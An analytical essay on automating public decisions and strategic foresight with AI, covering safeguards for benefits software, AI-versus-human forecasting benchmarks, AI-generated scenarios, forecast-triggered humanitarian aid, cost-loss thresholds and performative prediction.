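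A deployer should start with a trial on a limited number of cases and compare the results with those of the old process, as Amsterdam did. It should also test how well its staff decide without the software, because measuring the software's accuracy won't show this. But a trial can miss a rare harm. If nobody suffers serious harm in 1,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 people in a million cases. A short trial also can't reveal effects that take years to appear or that arise only when every deployer adopts the same model.

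Permission to use the software should expire after, say, three years unless someone renews it. The deployer then has to justify keeping the system, so critics don't have to gather enough evidence to stop one that is already running. This works only if refusing to renew is a realistic option, which it would not be if the agency could no longer pay anyone without the software.

The agency needs enough practised staff to handle claims that can't wait. If a fifth of its claimants would miss their rent without a quick decision, it would need 20 caseworkers to handle those 10,000 claims a year. To keep them in practice, it could give them a random 5% of all claims to decide without seeing the software's decision. Each caseworker would get 125 of these 2,500 claims a year, leaving most of their time for appeals and difficult cases. The agency could also use the sample to compare the software's decisions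 with the caseworkers' on ordinary claims.

A written plan for returning to human decisions may fail for reasons nobody thought of, such as records that only the supplier's software can open. An agency could find such problems by switching the software off in one office for a week each year and measuring the backlog. It should also record which version of the rules decided each case, so that it can find and repay everyone a faulty version affected. Neither repayment nor switching the software off later can undo an eviction or a prison term, so the agency should delay effects of that kind until the person has had time to appeal.

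Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary, since the more money a limit costs, the harder organisations will try to get around it. The same pressure applies to these conditions. In a year when the software works well, 20 caseworkers who mostly duplicate its work are an obvious place to save money. A legislature could protect them by allowing the agency to use the software only while it keeps them.

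The effort put into keeping people in practice should depend on how much harm a software failure would do. A film recommendation service, for example, doesn't need staff ready to take over. Keeping people in practice can also harm claimants if the software makes better decisions than the caseworkers, because those in the 5% sample would get worse decisions in order to protect everyone else against a failure. The agency can avoid most of this harm by having the caseworker record her decision first, then running the software and reviewing any case where the two disagree before the claimant receives an answer.

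## May foresight work itself be automated?

Expiry dates and practised caseworkers are ways to prepare for futures that nobody can predict with confidence. Foresight teams now give AI much of the work of identifying which futures to prepare for. In an exercise, a team usually scans for signs of change, forecasts what it can, builds scenarios, chooses which of them to plan for, and advises whoever has to decide. AI can help at every stage, but its work is much easier to check at some stages than at others.

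### Scanning for signs of change

The World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 foresight experts from 55 countries in mid-2025. UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* reports that the experts used AI mainly to analyse trends (69%), develop scenarios (63%) and scan the horizon (60%). In the private sector 93% said they had the skills to use AI in this work, against 53% in the public sector. According to the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), most respondents treat AI as a research assistant that gathers and summarises information well but can't judge what matters.

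The German project that Erdmann and Kimpeler led used such an assistant. Software collected articles from general and scientific news that combined terms such as "digital", "research" and "governance". A language-processing program then grouped them by topic, which revealed themes that the team wouldn't have had time to find by reading.

Such a search can't find a change that nobody has written about. *Futures Research*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, lists dependence on existing data among AI's limits. Human experts also learn from the past, but they can call a benefits office and ask what has changed. An AI interviewer could make the same call, though somebody would have to think of calling that office.

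### Do machines forecast better than people?

Forecasting is the easiest stage to test, because the event either happens or it doesn't. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has AI bots answer the same questions as its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of bots against a team of professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

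| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---:|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck. This doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, because scores vary so much between questions that a modest difference could go unnoticed. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The bot team consisted of the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 scored much lower, at −12.08.

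Bots have done even better in another Metaculus competition. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August and that AI held five of the top ten places. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, has several models make forecasts, and uses another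 model to weigh their reasoning.

The superforecasters' forecasts date from 2024, so the Institute must estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they also worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, though superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable.

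It also suggests that some AI systems may copy market prices. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August and found none that reliably beat the market price. The superforecasters didn't either, so the problem applies to people as much as to machines. Copying matters for foresight because a question about benefits policy in 2035 has no market price to copy.

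*AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against relying on another kind of evidence, tests in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened, because the answer may have leaked into the model's training data or search results.

Advice on policy also needs conditional forecasts, which state what is likely to happen *if* something else does. Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, however, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these.

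Even a good conditional forecast may not reveal causes. Suppose agencies that automate benefit decisions later face more appeals. They may have automated because claims were already rising, in which case appeals would have increased anyway. A minister needs to know what automating would change. The Institute is studying this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, alter one thing and play on. Real policy decisions can't be replayed this way, so success in the game would be encouraging but indirect evidence.

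Good forecasters also share blind spots. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one.

### Scenarios written by machines

Nobody can score a scenario for 2045 in the same way, and a scenario doesn't have to come true to be useful. Researchers have therefore asked people to judge scenarios, which tests how convincing the scenarios are.

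Kozachek (2023), in *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, gave 42 experts one-sentence scenarios about Europe without telling them who or what had written them. The experts recognised the human scenarios only about a third of the time, and took GPT-3's for human more than half the time. But the models hardly distinguished between dates. GPT-4 made renewable hydrogen "mainstream" in 2030, "vital" in 2040 and "integral" in 2050. These models are now very old, and newer ones may not repeat themselves in this way, but the study is still a warning that a scenario can sound expert without containing much thought about time.

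In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI notices consequences that people miss. They used the Futures Wheel, an exercise in which participants list the direct effects of a development, then the effects of those effects, and so on. They ran AI agents 30 times on each of four products, including an AI toy and a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and ended up with 103 risks. They also held sessions with 42 experts and 42 laypeople.

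The agents produced more systemic risks, which could spread through society. The experts' risks were fewer and narrower, but raters judged them more likely. Laypeople raised more emotional concerns. Fröhling and colleagues propose using agents for breadth and people for context. However, they had filtered the agents' output for systemic risks, which probably explains part of the difference, and different experts rated the two sets. Nobody yet knows which of the risks will materialise.

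Software can also build scenarios without a language model. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that takes a list of actors, possible events and the rules connecting them, then works out every distinct outcome it can reach within a set number of events. A workshop usually has time for only three to five scenarios. The program doesn't rank outcomes by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage, and it can be rerun whenever conditions change.

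In one trial, it began with relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Its scenarios put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that were at war by January 2026. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three about 2% of the time. But the researchers wrote the rules after the wars had begun, so hindsight may have helped. In a second trial, on shipping, the scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

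The program's analysts still decide which actors, events and outcomes matter. If they leave out refugees, no scenario will be about refugees, however many the program generates.

### Should AI only support human judgement?

The later stages of foresight work are choosing which scenarios to plan for and advising on what to do. Researchers have proposed having one language model play a panel of experts and stakeholders who agree on criteria, weigh them and select a scenario. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) defines strategic foresight as the ability to judge uncertain, high-stakes business outcomes accurately. If that is all foresight involves, a machine that forecasts better than people should do the choosing and advising too.

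In *From Prediction to Foresight*, Pérez-Ortiz (2024) coined the term "responsible computational foresight" for the ethical use of AI and computer models to explore and shape possible futures. Under her five groups of principles, practitioners should aim for sustainability and justice between generations; be transparent and include the people concerned; consider how social, economic and environmental systems interact; explore several futures and keep revising them; and use sound methods and data.

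On this view, AI should support people's judgement and never replace it. People must be able to question the AI's assumptions and data, or they risk what she calls "Garbage In, Gospel Out", where people treat an answer based on bad input as unquestionable.

Her argument rests on two claims. The first is that AI lacks common sense and reasoning, but the forecasting results have made much of that outdated. The second is that choosing a future involves values, negotiation and responsibility to the people affected, which remains true however accurate AI becomes.

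The case for replacing human judgement is therefore strongest in forecasting. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander, so a small charity may have to choose between a machine's forecast and none. Pérez-Ortiz cites research in which forecasters with an AI assistant were 23% more accurate than those with a weaker AI model, but that figure doesn't compare them with AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when a machine is more accurate than people, people who have the final say tend to make its answers worse. If that holds for forecasting, an official who adjusts every forecast from such a machine by instinct will make the forecasts less accurate overall.

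People may still improve on AI where they have information it lacks, or are more willing to disagree with the crowd. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on American interest rates in which the AI system did about as well as the market, partly because it relied on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters were certain it would happen, while the AI system's forecast fluctuated below 90%. One type of question is too little evidence to show whether people generally improve on AI, but an organisation could track its own staff's adjustments to AI forecasts and stop allowing them if they don't help.

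### When a forecast releases money

A forecast becomes a decision when somebody agrees in advance to act on it. In anticipatory humanitarian action, for example, aid agencies agree on a threshold, a plan and a budget. When a forecast crosses the threshold, the money goes out before the disaster.

One of the best-documented cases is the flood on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020. The United Nations had set aside about $5.2 million and agreed on a two-step trigger. Agencies would prepare when a global flood model gave more than a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood, and act when Bangladesh's five-day forecast put the river at least 85 centimetres above the official danger level. The forecasts met the first condition on 4 July and the second on 11 July. The World Food Programme then sent about 23,000 households 4,500 taka each, roughly $53, by mobile phone.

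Pople and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, compared households that received the money with similar ones that did not. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed less on expensive terms. The households weren't assigned at random, so other differences may explain some of this. The main comparison was between cash and no cash, so the study is weaker evidence that early cash helps more than the same amount paid after a flood.

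Officials had made the difficult choices when they wrote the plan, so the forecast determined when to pay and they didn't need to debate it while the water rose.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting against a possible disaster costs *C* whether or not the disaster comes, and prevents a loss *L* if it does. If the disaster has probability *p*, not acting leads to an average loss of *pL*. Acting is therefore worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

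If acting costs €1 million and would prevent a loss of €5 million, the agency should act when the probability of a flood is above 20%. At 10%, it would spend €1 million to avoid an expected loss of €500,000. At 30%, it would avoid an expected loss of €1.5 million for the same spending. *L* includes only the damage that acting would prevent. If the flood would destroy €20 million of property and early aid could save €5 million of it, using €20 million as *L* would wrongly lower the threshold to 5%.

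The agency has to choose *C* and *L* before any forecast arrives, and the choice depends on what it thinks is important.

| What the agency counts | *C* (€ million) | *L* (€ million) | Act above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The original figures | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Only damage to property | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Hunger and missed schooling as well | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Original loss, but cash still helps families if no flood comes | 0.4 | 5 | 8% |

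With a 15% chance of a flood, the agency would act only in the last two cases. A better forecasting model can't determine which row is right, because the rows differ in whose losses count and how much.

The two kinds of error also affect different people, since a false alarm wastes donors' money and a missed flood harms villagers. A donor that wants to avoid embarrassment will prefer a high threshold, much as the imaginary benefits agency undercounted its claimants' losses. Villagers can't vote in the donor's country, so democratic authorisation there would give them no say.

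Agencies also need to explain false alarms in advance. If forecasts of a 20% chance of flooding are reliable, four out of five will not be followed by a flood. An agency that acts on every such forecast is breaking even, but it will look incompetent after three false alarms in a row unless everyone agreed beforehand on the threshold for acting.

### When acting changes what happens

A river forecast that triggers cash payments to villagers doesn't change the river's height, but many other forecasts influence what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call this performative prediction in their 2020 paper of the same name.

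Suppose 1,000 families in a district will go hungry without help. An agency sends one food parcel for each family in its forecast, and 60% of the parcels save a family from hunger. If the agency forecasts *f* hungry families, 1,000 − 0.6*f* families will go hungry.

| Round | Forecast and parcels sent | Families who go hungry |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 2 | 400 | 760 |
| 3 | 760 | 544 |
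| Eventually | 625 | 625 |

The forecast of 1,000 looks far too high, because only 400 families went hungry. If the agency responds by using each season's result as its next forecast, the forecast eventually settles at 625, and 225 more families go hungry than in the first round. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, since the forecast matches the outcome it produces and retraining the model changes nothing.

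Retraining doesn't always reach a stable forecast, either. If each parcel could save 1.2 families from hunger, the agency's response to a forecast of 1,000 would leave nobody hungry. The retrained model would then forecast zero, and the agency would send nothing to 1,000 hungry families.

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, a danger that Pérez-Ortiz associates with superforecasting. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. People will then credit the system with accuracy, even though its prediction contributed to the failure.

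### How to evaluate a forecast that triggers action

The food agency would do better to forecast how many families would go hungry *without* its help, and to estimate separately how much its help achieves. It can't observe how many would have gone hungry in districts where it has sent parcels, but it could compare districts just below its threshold for sending them with districts just above it. If the threshold is 20%, districts with forecasts of 19% and 21% should be much alike, except that only the 21% districts get parcels. This avoids withholding aid for an experiment, though it shows little about districts at much higher risk.

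Triggers based on physical events are easier to check. An agency can compare the forecast water level with the river gauge reading whether or not it paid anyone. It should keep the original forecasts so that nobody can revise them later.

Where a forecaster makes its mistakes also matters. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose two floods occur, *C* is €1 million, *L* is €5 million, and the agency acts when the forecast probability is above 20%.

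| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability given to first flood | 50% | 90% |
| Probability given to second flood | 25% | 15% |
| Average Brier score | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Cost of acting plus preventable losses | €2 million | €6 million |

B has the better score but misses the second flood. Its greater confidence about the first flood makes no difference, because 50% was already enough to release the money. A full test would include years without floods, when A might raise more false alarms than B. Still, an agency that buys the top system on a leaderboard may not get the one that would serve it best.

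### Keeping several futures open

These tests don't work for scenario exercises. If a city's planners imagine it running out of water in 2040, and the city builds a reservoir and never runs out, the scenario was wrong as a forecast but may have been a great success. Evaluators can instead ask whether the exercise changed any plans, and whether it covered futures the organisation had been ignoring.

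Adding a machine's probabilities to scenarios could undermine this. If participants learn that one future has an 85% chance, they may stop thinking about the others. The cost-loss rule gives them a good reason not to. If spending €2 million now would prevent a €50 million loss, a future with only a 10% chance deserves preparation, because 10% exceeds the 4% threshold. Participants could also discuss every scenario before seeing a forecast.

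Taking part in foresight work has effects that reading a finished report doesn't. Persson, Amann and colleagues, in *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, argue that managers who feel no ownership of scenarios are unlikely to act on them. They ran a workshop on recycling for ten managers of a municipal company in Borås, Sweden. The managers worked with seven themes, such as energy prices and who should handle waste, each with two or three possible directions. Two groups each picked a combination of directions, ChatGPT turned it into a scenario, and the groups discussed what the scenario would mean for the company.

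Here people chose the elements of the story and AI wrote it. But the managers were listening to a presentation while the facilitator wrote the prompts, so they still couldn't see how their choices became a story. They could have watched the facilitator work, or struck out whatever ChatGPT had added. The workshop also included only management. Residents who sort the waste and workers who collect it might have chosen other themes.

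A language model can play a resident, but a simulated resident can't agree to a plan or complain when it fails. It also can't report something that has never been written down, such as which families have nowhere to store a third bin. *Instant scenarios*, by the OECD's public-sector innovation team, advises anyone who makes scenarios with AI to disclose that they used it and to check the scenarios for bias. Disclosure helps participants challenge the scenarios, provided they can still change them.

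People affected by a forecast-triggered scheme can contribute most before it starts. In a flood plan, villagers could say whether losing a cow is worse than losing a month's schooling, how many false alarms they would tolerate, and whether they would prefer cash or transport. The agency could turn their answers into values of *C* and *L*, publish the resulting threshold, and review it with them after each season. The river forecast could then be fully automated.
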